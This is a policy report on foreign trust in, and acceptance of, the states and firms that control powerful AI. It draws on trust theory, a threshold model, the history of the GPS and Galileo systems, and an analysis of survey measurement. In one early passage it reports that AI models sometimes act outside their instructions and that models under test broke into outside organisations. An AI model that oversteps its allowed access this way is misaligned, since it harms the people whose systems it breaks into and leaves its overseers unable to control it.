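# Public and foreign trust in the states and firms that control powerful AI

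## Trust, legitimacy and who needs them

A few governments and companies control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their decisions affect everyone else. Most outsiders cannot inspect the systems, and hardly any have a vote on how they are used, least of all people in other countries. Whether outsiders tolerate this depends partly on whether they trust those in control and partly on whether they think those in control have a right to that power. Scholars of management, philosophy and politics have studied both questions for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and their vocabulary applies to it fairly well.

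### Holders and overseers

In this report, a holder is a state or firm that controls a powerful AI system and decides how to use it. The two most important states are the United States and China. Their agencies use AI and their laws apply to companies on their soil, so a foreigner who worries about an American or Chinese firm usually has to worry about its government too. The leading American firms are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the leading Chinese firms include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The definition fits less well when developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as some do, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the models without permission.

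An overseer is a body that inspects, licenses or restrains holders. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators legal powers and provides for mandatory assessments of high-risk systems. Britain and several other countries have AI security or safety institutes, government bodies that test models for dangerous abilities but generally cannot forbid a release. Outside evaluators such as METR, an American non-profit, run their own tests and depend largely on the firms for access.

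People have proposed many more overseers for AI than exist. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a survey paper from the research organisation RAND, sorts the proposals by who would be in charge: the national government, a foreign one, a group of states, a public-private partnership, the industry itself, or nobody. Some proposals blur the line between running AI and overseeing it. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would clearly be an overseer, keeping a register of approved operators and inspecting the sites where they train models. But a "CERN for AI", a laboratory that member states fund jointly, could run cutting-edge systems itself, and would then need its own overseer.

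As of late 2026, the leading AI systems can write and run software for hours with little supervision, find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, and persuade people to change their minds. They also sometimes act outside their instructions. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed during the year that models under test had broken into outside organisations. The systems' useful and dangerous skills are largely the same. A system that can find holes in a hospital's software so that the hospital can close them can find them just as well for an attacker. Whoever controls the system largely decides how it is used, and outsiders such as a foreign ministry may learn of that decision only afterwards, if at all.

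### What trust is

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another. The trusting party expects the other party to do a particular thing that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other party. Their model covers two identifiable individuals, such as colleagues or a worker and a boss, so it has to be extended to apply to a state or a company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* allows this extension, but says trust in institutions makes sense only if it shares the important features of trust between people, a condition most philosophers would accept.

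Three grounds support the expectation: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means competence in the domain at issue, which does not guarantee competence in others, so a superb analyst may be hopeless with customers. Benevolence means that the trusted party wants to do the trusting party good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means that the trusted party sticks to principles the trusting party finds acceptable. A company that openly and unfailingly pursues profit at all costs is consistent, but by this definition it has integrity only in the eyes of people who accept that principle.

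Trust can fail if any one of these is missing. Mayer and colleagues imagine a mentor who is able and honest but has no particular attachment to a junior employee. The junior might not confess a mistake, since the mentor might use the confession for the good of the company. Foreign publics are often in the junior's position, because a holder's first loyalties are to its shareholders or its own voters. Mayer and colleagues also describe a manager who treats one favourite generously and others badly. The favourite benefits but still has to wonder when the manager will betray them. Some small allies of large states might have the same worry.

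They also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it second-hand, whereas they can judge benevolence only after dealing with someone over time. In this account, people who have no information yet rely on their general propensity to trust, which varies with personality, upbringing and culture. These were propositions about workplaces, offered for others to test. If they hold for AI, people abroad who have never dealt with a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou will judge it mainly by its reputation for keeping its word, and many who say whether they trust it will only be reporting how trusting they are in general.

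The political theorist Russell Hardin offered a more hard-headed account. In a passage from his *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that the research project InterPARES Trust reproduces, he argues that one party trusts another when it thinks the other has an interest in taking its interests seriously. The other party values the relationship and wants it to continue, so it "encapsulates" the first party's interests in its own, even if it feels no kindness. If a cloud company looks after a foreign customer's data because it wants the customer back next year, Hardin would count that as a good reason to trust the company.

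Mayer and colleagues set the profit motive aside when they define benevolence, while Hardin's account allows trust to rest on it. Hardin's account suits states and firms better in one respect, because outsiders can often identify a holder's interests but rarely its feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a weakness in this account with a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. His interest in the relationship is real and his conduct is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew the reason. An interest in continuing a relationship gives someone reason to serve the other side's interests only as far as is needed to continue it.

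A further problem arises when one side is far stronger. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* (Farrell 2004) repeats Hardin's example of someone who holds a gun to another person's head and knows what that person will do without needing to trust them. A holder of powerful AI with an overwhelming lead would be in roughly the same position and would not need to trust anybody. Others would lose the reason to trust it that Hardin describes, because it would no longer depend on keeping the relationship going.

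### Reliance, trustworthiness and acceptance

People rely on many things that they do not trust. The philosopher Annette Baier argued that people can feel betrayed when someone they trust lets them down, but only disappointed when they merely relied on that person. An alarm clock that fails to ring, for example, disappoints its owner but does not betray them. Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. Some say goodwill and others say moral commitment. Those who treat trust as an estimate of risk do not distinguish it from reliance, and critics fault them for this. The distinction is worth keeping for AI, because we can infer little about what a business thinks of a developer's intentions from the fact that it uses the developer's model every day because the model works.

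The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, past a certain point, the more one party monitors and constrains another, the less it is trusting that party. So when an overseer inspects a holder, the public needs less trust in the holder but more in the overseer.

A party is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, complains that public debate dwells on trust, which is an attitude, and hardly discusses trustworthiness. Trust is valuable to those who give it only if they place it well. She gives an example of misplaced trust, the professionals who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and one of misplaced distrust, the parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than the disease. Being widely trusted doesn't show that someone deserves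 trust, because untrustworthy people have to appear trustworthy to succeed.

"More trust" is therefore a poor goal for AI policy, or for anything else. O'Neill wants people to trust only the trustworthy, and she thinks audits and other forms of accountability can help by deterring bad conduct and giving non-experts evidence they can use. But by her account, public trust fell over two or three decades of increasingly strict accountability, partly because much of the resulting information was useless to ordinary people. Technical reports on AI models may have the same problem.

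Acceptance is about behaviour. People and states accept a holder's position when they comply with its rules, cooperate, buy its products and share data with it, and they withhold acceptance when they resist, hedge or build rivals. Trust often leads to acceptance, but Mayer and colleagues note that people can also cooperate without it because the weaker party has no alternative, an outside authority would punish cheating, or both sides want the same thing. Widespread use of American chatbots in a country may therefore reflect trust in American firms or a lack of alternatives. Mayer and colleagues also quote the sociologist Diego Gambetta's warning that coerced cooperation makes later betrayal more likely.

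### The right to decide

Someone can be entirely trustworthy and still have no right to make a particular decision. Legitimacy concerns that right. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) separates two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, meaning to make rules and penalize those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. Surveys can measure this belief but can't establish whether the institution actually has the right.

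The sociological sense of legitimacy goes back to Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on a belief among those who obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) lists his three sources of this belief: long tradition, faith in a leader, and confidence in the legality of the system. Weber thought that order built on such belief is more stable than order built on self-interest or habit. The political theorist David Beetham objected that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of its subjects' beliefs, not simply when they believe it is legitimate. Suppose that citizens tell a pollster their government has every right to run a powerful AI system in secret, but also believe that officials must answer to parliament for everything they do. That government has legitimacy on a plain reading of Weber, but its legitimacy is doubtful on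 Beetham's account because the secrecy conflicts with what citizens believe about parliament, even if nobody has noticed the conflict yet.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough to give an international body the right to rule. Many states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Weak democracies often cannot realistically refuse, as with membership of the World Trade Organization. Even a healthy democracy is accountable to its own people, so its consent does little to legitimise a decision for the foreigners it also affects. Their alternative, as summarised by a critic, Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, combines the ongoing consent of democratic states with substantive tests, such as respect for basic human rights, and demands about knowledge, which require an institution to let outsiders question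 and revise its goals. They deliberately require less than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can jointly support.

They wrote about multilateral bodies, and an AI firm could fairly object that it sells a service and doesn't govern anyone. That is true for many products, but the objection weakens as the firm's choices start to bind people who never agreed to anything.

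Legitimacy also helps explain why institutions survive unpopular decisions. In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), the political scientist David Easton returned to his distinction between specific support, which depends on results, and diffuse support, which is general and lasts longer. According to the lecture notes *Political Support*, he compared diffuse support to a reservoir and divided it into legitimacy and trust. Someone can loathe a court's latest ruling and still think that the court should decide such cases. Easton also distinguished diffuse support from compliance, since fear can produce compliance too. Most AI overseers are only a few years old and have had little time to build diffuse support, so one bad decision may harm their standing more than it would harm a supreme court's.

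### A firm, a ministry and a patch

A hypothetical American firm has a model that is very good at finding security holes. A health ministry in a country with no AI developer of its own has seen the model catch flaws that the ministry's engineers missed, so it trusts the firm's ability in that domain. It doubts the firm's benevolence, since the firm answers to investors and to Washington, but it buys the service anyway because no alternative is nearly as good. The ministry accepts and relies on the service while trusting the firm on only one of three grounds.

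Suppose the firm discovers a dangerous flaw in the country's hospital computers and fixes it remotely without asking. The ministry may agree that the fix was good and still object that nobody in the country gave the firm the right to alter hospital machines. Better motives would not answer this objection, because they would not have given the firm permission.

The firm can draw a serious reply from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz holds that an authority is normally justified if people who follow its directives do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than they would by judging for themselves. Expertise can therefore count towards a right to direct others, and a firm that understands hospital security better than the ministry has the beginnings of a case. But the relevant reasons are the ministry's, and the ministry,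 in doubting the firm's motives, doubts that the firm will act on those reasons rather than its own. However skilled the firm is at finding flaws, the ministry cannot tell whether Raz's condition holds unless it can find out how the firm decides which flaws to fix and which to keep quiet about.

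## How trust decides whether outsiders accept a holder of powerful AI

A health ministry that doubts its American AI supplier still has to decide whether to keep buying from it. The ministry cannot see inside the firm, so it has to bet on how the firm will behave. The sociologist James Coleman modelled this kind of decision in *Foundations of social theory* (1990). *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* summarises his model as saying that the decision to trust depends on what a person expects to gain and lose by it. The same reasoning suggests a rough rule that outsiders will accept or reject a holder of powerful AI depending on what they expect to gain and lose by accepting it.

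### The acceptance threshold

Suppose an outsider believes with probability p that the holder is restrained, meaning that it will not use its system to the outsider's harm. If the belief is right, accepting the holder's position brings a gain G. If it is wrong, accepting brings a loss L. Refusing, whether by buying elsewhere or by going without, is worth u. On average, accepting is worth pG − (1 − p)L, so the outsider accepts when

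pG − (1 − p)L ≥ u

The left side equals p(G + L) − L, so the condition becomes

p ≥ (L + u) / (G + L)

The right side is the acceptance threshold, the lowest level of trust at which accepting makes sense. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, to illustrate how the threshold changes.

| Situation | G | L | u | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0.8 |
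| A system that can do more harm | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Inspection prevents three quarters of the loss | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dependence makes refusing cost 5 | 10 | 40 | −5 | 0.7 |
| A good alternative makes refusing worth 5 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 0.9 |

In the starting case, the outsider could lose four times what it could gain, so it must be at least 80% confident in the holder. A more dangerous system raises that threshold to 90%. But more capable systems usually bring larger gains too. If the gain G rose in proportion to the loss L, from 10 to 22.5, the threshold would stay at 80%. Greater capability therefore requires more trust only if the possible harm grows faster than the benefit. That seems likely for systems that can break into networks, because shutting down a hospital does far more harm than patching its computers does good.

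Inspection greatly lowers the threshold, but only for people who trust the inspector. If the ministry thinks the inspection has an even chance of being worthless, its expected loss is 25 rather than 10, and it needs to be about 71% confident in the firm instead of 50%.

Dependence also lowers the confidence an outsider needs to accept, without raising anyone's opinion of the holder. An outsider who is 75% confident would refuse in the starting case but accept if refusing meant a loss of 5.

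Real outsiders don't have these numbers ready, and other people can influence whatever estimates they make. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes use stories to make costs look like benefits, until joining seems rational. A holder could do the same by making L seem smaller. The formula also has no natural place for legitimacy. The ministry complains that nobody gave the firm the right to alter hospital machines, which is a separate matter from the odds. The formula can at most count this as one more drawback of accepting.

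### What outsiders do when trust falls short

The easiest response is non-compliance. Users ignore the holder's terms, or officials ordered to adopt a system quietly keep working without it. Outsiders can also withhold data. The ministry might keep asking the model general questions but stop sending it maps of hospital networks. After the surveillance disclosures of 2013, foreign customers of American cloud firms also had to decide whether to withhold data. Withholding data limits the possible loss but makes the service less useful. Building a rival system costs far more and takes years, but once it exists, it makes refusing the holder much easier.

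All of these responses assume that refusing protects the outsider, but it may not. A firm that can alter hospital computers remotely might be able to do so whether or not the ministry is a customer. If refusers would suffer the same loss as everyone else, the loss cancels out of the comparison, leaving pG ≥ u. If u is zero, the outsider should then accept at any level of trust, however much it fears harm.

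The outsider could also try to stop the holder before its system is ready, through sanctions, sabotage or force. Suppose this pre-emption always works and leaves the outsider 20 worse off. With the starting numbers, accepting is worth 50p − 40, so pre-emption is better if p is below 0.4. With a loss of 90, it is better if p is below 0.7. Real pre-emption can fail or start a war, so it is less appealing than these figures imply. Even so, outsiders seem to have less reason to refuse and more reason to attack if the holder can harm them whether or not they consent.

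### Fair procedure, and people outside it

Non-compliance has been studied the longest of these responses, mostly in research on police and courts. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 about their views of the police and courts and how far they obeyed the law, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Reviewing the research that followed, Tyler (2015) concluded that people's belief in the legitimacy of legal authorities shapes compliance and cooperation at least as strongly as their worry about punishment. That belief depends heavily on procedural justice, meaning whether people think the authorities make decisions fairly and treat them fairly, whatever the outcome.

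Two surveys of New Yorkers in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support* also found that legitimacy strongly influenced people's compliance with the law, their cooperation with the police and their willingness to give the police more power. Fear of punishment has much less influence. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler cites a review by Robert MacCoun which found that people's estimates of their chance of being caught and punished explained about 5% of the variation in drug use.

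Surveys like these can't fully separate cause from effect, since people who obey the law anyway may find it easier to think well of the police. Still, the pattern is useful for a government that wants its own citizens to accept how it uses AI, because people may go along with decisions they dislike if they think the process is fair.

It is much less clear that this carries over to foreigners. A Chicago resident stopped by a police officer can explain herself, hear the officer's reasons, complain afterwards and vote in the next city election. A nurse in another country can do none of this when a firm in San Francisco decides which software flaws to fix. She may never hear about the decision, and she has no treatment to judge as fair or unfair. Tyler's studies also concern obedience to law, whereas a holder mostly wants business, data and political tolerance from foreigners. And a procedure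 can be fair to citizens while giving everyone else no protection, so foreigners who learn how it works may trust the holder less.

Fair procedure might still matter abroad if foreigners had some part in it, such as advance notice, a chance to object and an answer to their objections. The United States tried a modest version of this with satellite navigation, but by then other governments had started building their own systems.

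### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites whose signals let a receiver work out its position and the exact time. Anyone in the world can use the civilian signal for free. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, President Reagan promised to make GPS available to the world. But the US military kept control of it, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability. Foreigners who came to rely on GPS had no vote on these decisions, so their position was much like that of people who now rely on another country's AI.

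In 1998 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, explored a joint satellite navigation system with the United States. According to the Commission's *Galileo* (1999), which proposed a European alternative, the United States would not share control of GPS, primarily for military reasons. But if Europe committed itself to GPS as the global standard, the United States would consider giving it a role in civilian operations, promising continued free access, ending Selective Availability and giving notice before any planned withdrawal of the signal.

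The Commission advised against relying on GPS anyway and recommended an independent but compatible system, at a cost of €2.2–2.9 billion. It objected to leaving safety-critical navigation outside European control, and it worried that a monopolist could later impose charges. It also thought Europe had to move quickly, because the next generation of GPS would entrench American dominance and make entering the market "considerably more difficult, and probably impossible". In terms of the formula, the Commission expected refusal to become harder the longer Europe waited.

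Distrust was only one of Europe's reasons for building Galileo. Luc Tytgat, a Commission official, called GPS "a military solution and system", but he also complained that it would not provide the level of service Europe needed, according to Nextgov's *EU to launch homegrown satellite navigation system* (1999). GPS worked poorly in cities and in the far north. The Commission also hoped that building Galileo would create 20,000 jobs and win Europe a share of a market that it thought could reach €40 billion by 2005. It didn't object to a shut-off switch in principle, since it required in its own paper that Europe be able to deny Galileo to enemy forces in wartime.

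Lewis (2004) writes in *Galileo and GPS* that the fundamental reason for Galileo was politics and "at some level, a distrust of the United States". Yet he sees no chance that Washington would ever have shut off GPS for Europe. Many Americans found the European explanation so hard to believe that they suspected a hidden commercial or military motive.

The threshold offers a less conspiratorial explanation. If a home-grown system has large benefits of its own, refusing is worth nearly as much as accepting, so even a very small doubt can justify refusing. If the alternative in the starting case were worth 9, the threshold would rise to 0.98, and Europeans could have been 95% sure of American good faith and still have built Galileo. A rival system is therefore weak evidence of deep distrust. Japan, by contrast, issued a joint statement with the United States in 1998 on cooperation in the use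 of GPS, and then planned a regional system to supplement it.

China had better reason to doubt that GPS would always be available. In 1996, during a crisis over Taiwan, China lost track of two missiles during a test. The South China Morning Post reports "suggestions", which fall well short of proof, that the US military had deliberately disrupted GPS. But a retired senior official told Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, that the episode prompted China to build its own system, BeiDou. Another account, by Chen, cites an earlier incident in which the United States is said to have jammed the GPS of a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, and left it stranded.

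These stories are somewhat oversimplified. Chinese scientists had the idea for BeiDou in the 1980s, and Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski (2014), in *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs*, note that support for it inside China was not always firm. Even so, a country that might one day fight the United States could see the danger of guiding its missiles by an American signal without knowing what happened in 1996.

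Washington did try to reassure foreign users. President Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian signals, six years before his own deadline. This made civilian positions up to ten times more accurate. Lewis attributes the decision largely to a fear that the practice was giving other countries a reason to build their own systems. But Clinton also noted that the United States could still deny GPS to a particular region when its security was at risk, which remained the Chinese military's central concern even though it hardly mattered to a European airline.

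The satellites also kept the equipment for degrading the signal. The PNT Advisory Board, which advises the US government on GPS, had six members from abroad at its first meeting. Its *Meeting Minutes* (2007) record one participant's report that other nations "do not trust GPS", because they believed this equipment let the Pentagon turn the system off at any time. They overestimated what the equipment could do, but nearly seven years without its use had evidently not reassured them. The same participant said Galileo representatives had told him they would pay damages if they ever had to shut off their signal, which would directly reduce users' losses.

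An Australian board member argued that Selective Availability worked against the United States internationally and should end. He added that Imperial College was doing its own analysis of how GPS might fail, because the Americans had not shared theirs. Six months later the US government announced that it would buy the next generation of satellites without the feature. According to *Selective Availability*, a US government page, this made the 2000 decision permanent and removed a source of concern to users worldwide. Buying satellites without the feature was also more convincing than a promise, because it was harder to undo. The board's foreign members were heard and got the result they wanted, although we can't tell from the minutes whether they caused it. Europe continued with Galileo even after the announcement.

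Galileo opened its public service in December 2016, according to EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Infographic*, and China completed BeiDou in 2020. Neither replaced GPS for ordinary users. More than 4.5 billion devices can now use Galileo, according to EUSPA's *GNSS and your phone* (2026), and phones combine its signals with those of GPS. Having a rival system as a backup may even have made it easier to keep using GPS. If a backup cuts the possible loss from 40 to 10 and makes refusing worth 5, the threshold for acceptance is 0.75, slightly below the starting case's 0.8. American policy, as quoted by NDU Press (2022), also allows the country to use foreign navigation services to make GPS more resilient.

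### Does dependence make trust unnecessary?

A sceptic could instead conclude from this history that a holder with a good enough product can ignore what outsiders think of it. Foreigners complained about GPS for years but used it anyway. The number of civilian receivers rose from about 15,000 in 1991 to more than 15 million in 2007, and for most of that time the US military was either degrading the signal or keeping the equipment to do so. Charles Trimble, whose company made GPS receivers, told the advisory board that the commercial sector did not care what the government guaranteed, only what it provided. Even Europe, with its money and engineers, took almost 18 years to get from the Commission's proposal to a working public service.

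Much of this is true. Most countries could never realistically have built a satellite constellation, and an American diplomat who briefed the board counted only five other providers: Europe, Japan, China, Russia and India. A small country that wanted satellite navigation in 2000 had to use what was available. Many countries will be in the same position with advanced AI, a field in which 18 years is a very long time.

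But dependence makes trust irrelevant only when refusing is at least as bad as the worst the holder could do. In the starting case, outsiders would have to lose at least 40 by refusing. If the possible loss from accepting rises to 90 and they would still lose only 40 by refusing, the trust threshold is 0.5. Trust therefore stays irrelevant only if dependence deepens as fast as the system becomes more dangerous.

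Outsiders can also foresee dependence, and this is where the sceptic's argument is weakest. Europe and China paid for alternatives to GPS largely because they could not do without it in the short run. The American government didn't act as if dependence were enough to keep them using GPS, either. It gave up Selective Availability early, partly to discourage rivals. In 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers warning that Galileo's signals could overlap with a new American military signal. Lewis thinks such appeals often backfire when they seem heavy-handed, and that this one may have. By 2003 the American government had recognised that it could not stop Galileo, and in 2004 it accepted an independent European system in return for protection of its military signal and fair access for American companies.

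Research on policing also supports this, though less directly. *Obeying the Law in America* concludes that police and courts struggle to enforce the law when they can rely only on their power to punish. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, add that threats can weaken people's own commitment to rules. Dependence differs somewhat from a threat, however. A hospital that would close without a foreign AI service may resent the supplier and still follow its terms exactly.

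AI also differs from satellite navigation in ways that could support either side of this argument. A GPS receiver only receives signals, so the worst the Air Force could do to most users was cut off the signal or make it inaccurate. An AI service reads its customers' documents and may act inside their networks. The leader in AI might also use its own systems to stay ahead of rivals or obstruct them, whereas the United States could not use GPS this way against Galileo. That would prolong other countries' dependence, but those that expected it would have a reason to act early, and possibly to try to stop the leader outright. On the other hand, a country can download a model if its developer has published the weights, and there was no similar way to obtain a satellite constellation.

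## How trust is measured and where the measures mislead

Outsiders accept a holder of powerful AI when their confidence in it passes some threshold, but nobody can observe that confidence directly. Researchers infer it from what people say, choose and do, which also depends on other things, such as how a pollster phrased a question or whether people had any alternative. This is partly why published figures for trust in AI companies differ enormously.

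### Single questions

Most published figures come from single survey questions, which are cheap to ask and quick to answer. The answers depend heavily on the task the pollster mentions. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults in the spring how much they trusted AI to do four things. On the same scale, 47% of them had at least a fair amount of trust in it to provide accurate information, but only 23% had that much trust in it to make ethical decisions. If a pollster asks only whether people trust AI, each respondent has to imagine a task, and the pollster doesn't learn which one.

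Earlier questions can also influence the answer. In a poll on the website of the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026), respondents said whether technology companies have too much influence in Washington, whether the Trump Administration is too close to them, and who benefits most from the president's AI policies. The next listed question was how much they trusted the administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. If the pollsters kept to that order, respondents had been thinking about the companies' political influence just before they rated their trust.

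People's answers to a single question are also unstable. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,241 Americans whom the centre interviewed twice, about four months apart. Their average view of AI's likely effect on the country hardly changed, but the correlation between a person's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Some people had presumably changed their minds, while others had just picked a neighbouring option on a different day, and one question cannot distinguish between the two.

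### Scales for ability, benevolence and integrity

Researchers can reduce this noise by asking several questions and averaging the answers. Suppose that 60% of the variation in answers to one question reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. Averaging three equally good questions would raise that share to about 82%, using the standard formula: 3 × 0.6 / (1 + 2 × 0.6).

A scale can also cover each of the three grounds for trust. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) measured benevolence by asking whether people trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents Morning Consult polling that touches on all three grounds. About 24% of Americans agreed that AI companies are innovative and their technology impressive. Only 13% agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit the harm their products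 could do, and the same share agreed that they are upfront about risks.

In the same survey, 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Low agreement with a statement therefore doesn't show that everyone else disagreed with it. A proper scale has to let people disagree with each item or say they don't know.

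Averaging a person's ratings can also hide the most important one. Trust can fail if a firm seems to lack any one of ability, integrity or benevolence, so someone who rates it 5 out of 5 on the first two and 1 on the third may refuse to deal with it. Their average rating would still be 3.7, which looks like moderate trust.

### Forced choices and conjoint experiments

Some pollsters make people choose among institutions. Caridi-Doyle and his colleagues at RAND, for example, gave Americans six types of organisation to choose from. Forced choice ranks options well, but even the winner may be trusted very little. When the consultancy Veleonis and its polling partner asked registered voters which of eight large companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, Google came first with 10%. According to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026),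 59% chose none of them or were unsure. If voters had been made to pick a company, Google might have looked far more popular.

People's choice of who should regulate AI may not reflect trust at all. In the Annenberg survey, 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI and 15% wanted the states to. But Anthropic (2026) found almost no difference in trust, with 20% trusting the federal government to make decisions about AI and 19% trusting state and local government. Many people apparently see the federal government as the legitimate regulator of AI, whether or not they trust it to do the job well.

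Pollsters can also test whether support for an option holds when they mention a drawback. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when it required the United States to cede control. A conjoint experiment tests the effects of many features at once. Researchers might show each person two imaginary AI firms whose home country, owners, inspectors and safety record vary at random, and ask which should run a hospital's systems. If people choose firms with outside inspectors more or less often than other firms, the researchers can attribute the difference to the inspectors, because they were assigned at random.

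The average result can still mislead. Suppose that 40% of people always choose the inspected firm, while the other 60% slightly dislike inspections and choose it 45% of the time. The inspected firm is then chosen 67% of the time, although most people would prefer no inspections. The firms are also imaginary, so people face no consequences for a bad choice.

### Money and behaviour

Economists add real stakes with the trust game. One player receives $10 and can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. A sender who gives up all $10 gains $5 if the second player returns half of the $30, and loses $10 if the second player keeps everything. If those are the only two outcomes, the acceptance threshold is 10 / (5 + 10), so a sender who only wants to make money should be at least two-thirds confident that the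 second player will return half.

Senders may also give money because they are generous or enjoy a gamble. Experimenters can estimate the effect of generosity by running a version of the game in which the second player can't return anything. But a trust game with Google as the second player would reveal little, because the company doesn't need $30 and would want to look good in the experiment.

Purchases, vaccinations and compliance with treaties have higher stakes, but people and governments can act in these ways without trust. Their behaviour is good evidence of trust only if they had a real alternative and stood to lose something if their trust was misplaced.

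### Why three surveys gave 50%, 15% and −14

Three surveys of Americans within about nine months measured trust in the companies that develop AI. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) put it at 50%, Anthropic's survey at 15% and Morning Consult's at −14.

| | Fathom | Anthropic | Laughlin (Morning Consult) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 28 August–4 September 2025 | 1 November–11 December 2025 | 6 May 2026 |
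| Sample | 2,036 | 51,993, aged 16 and over | 1,048 adults |
| Trust whom? | "Technology companies that are developing AI" | AI companies | AI companies |
| To do what? | "ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails" | Make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Use AI responsibly |
| Answer options | A lot, some, not too much, not at all, don't know | Not given in the report | Can or cannot be trusted; full wording not given |
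| Headline figure | "A lot" plus "some" | Share who trust | Share who say "can" minus share who say "cannot" |

All three organisations had an interest in the subject. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes independent bodies to verify AI products, so its case is stronger if people trust independent experts more than companies. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers. Anthropic commissioned its survey from the pollster YouGov and published the results alongside its own proposals for regulating AI, although the 15% is unflattering to an AI company. Morning Consult sells brand-tracking data. It offers Laughlin's report in exchange for readers' contact details, and the report warns that distrust is a growing threat to the industry.

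Unlike the other two numbers, the −14 is a net figure, the percentage who trust the companies minus the percentage who don't. In Fathom's survey, 50% trusted the companies and 42% didn't, a net figure of +8, so the gap between Fathom and Morning Consult is 22 points. If 8% of Morning Consult's respondents didn't know, as in Fathom's survey, then 39% trusted the companies and 53% didn't. Changes over time could explain much of the difference between 50% and 39%. On a general Morning Consult question about trust in AI, the share answering "a lot" or "some" fell from 44% in August 2025 to 37% in May 2026.

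The 35-point gap between Fathom and Anthropic is harder to explain. Sampling error accounts for very little of it, since the margins of error are about 2 points for Fathom and 0.6 for Anthropic. The most likely cause is the answer format. Fathom's 50% combines the 30% of respondents who trusted the companies "some" with the 20% who trusted them "a lot". If Anthropic's respondents had to tick the institutions they trusted, many who had only some trust in the AI companies may have left them unticked.

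But a stricter format should have lowered trust in every institution. Trust in independent experts was 56% in Fathom's survey and 43% in Anthropic's, a difference of 13 points, and the difference for the federal government was 22 points. The difference for companies was 35 points, so between 13 and 22 of those points apply to companies in particular. This is a rough estimate, because the labels differed slightly and a change of format need not lower every figure equally. Still, the ranking also changed, since Fathom's respondents trusted technology companies more than federal agencies, even counting only those who answered "a lot", whereas Anthropic's trusted AI companies less than the federal government.

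The task probably explains most of this remainder. People can expect companies to build guardrails, if only to avoid lawsuits, without wanting them to decide how AI is developed and used. YouGov's questions show that changing the task can move the answer by 24 points, although they were about AI itself rather than the companies.

Fathom may also have reached more AI enthusiasts. In its survey, 48% of people used AI at least weekly, compared with 37% in YouGov's survey the following spring. Anthropic found that the heaviest users trust every institution more. But even if weekly users were 40 points more trusting than everyone else, the 11-point difference in usage would raise overall trust by only about 4 points.

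Each of the three figures is at least partly accurate. About half of Americans had at least some trust in technology companies to put guardrails on AI, but far fewer trusted AI companies to make the decisions.

### People who don't know

Many people have no settled opinion of AI companies. Morning Consult also asks whether people trust particular brands to "do the right thing". In the spring of 2026, on average across leading AI brands, 25% of Americans trusted the brand, 17% distrusted it and 58% had no opinion. The same result could accurately be reported as 25% trust, net trust of +8, or 60% trust among people with an opinion. When Morning Consult calculated distrust only among people who had heard of each brand, AI was the tenth most distrusted of 198 categories.

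When asked about Anthropic, 73% of adults gave no opinion. Yet in a CNBC survey of young Americans, more than three quarters did not trust its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that only 59% of people aged 18 to 29 had heard of Claude, the company's AI model. Many of the young people who distrusted Amodei were probably judging AI bosses in general.

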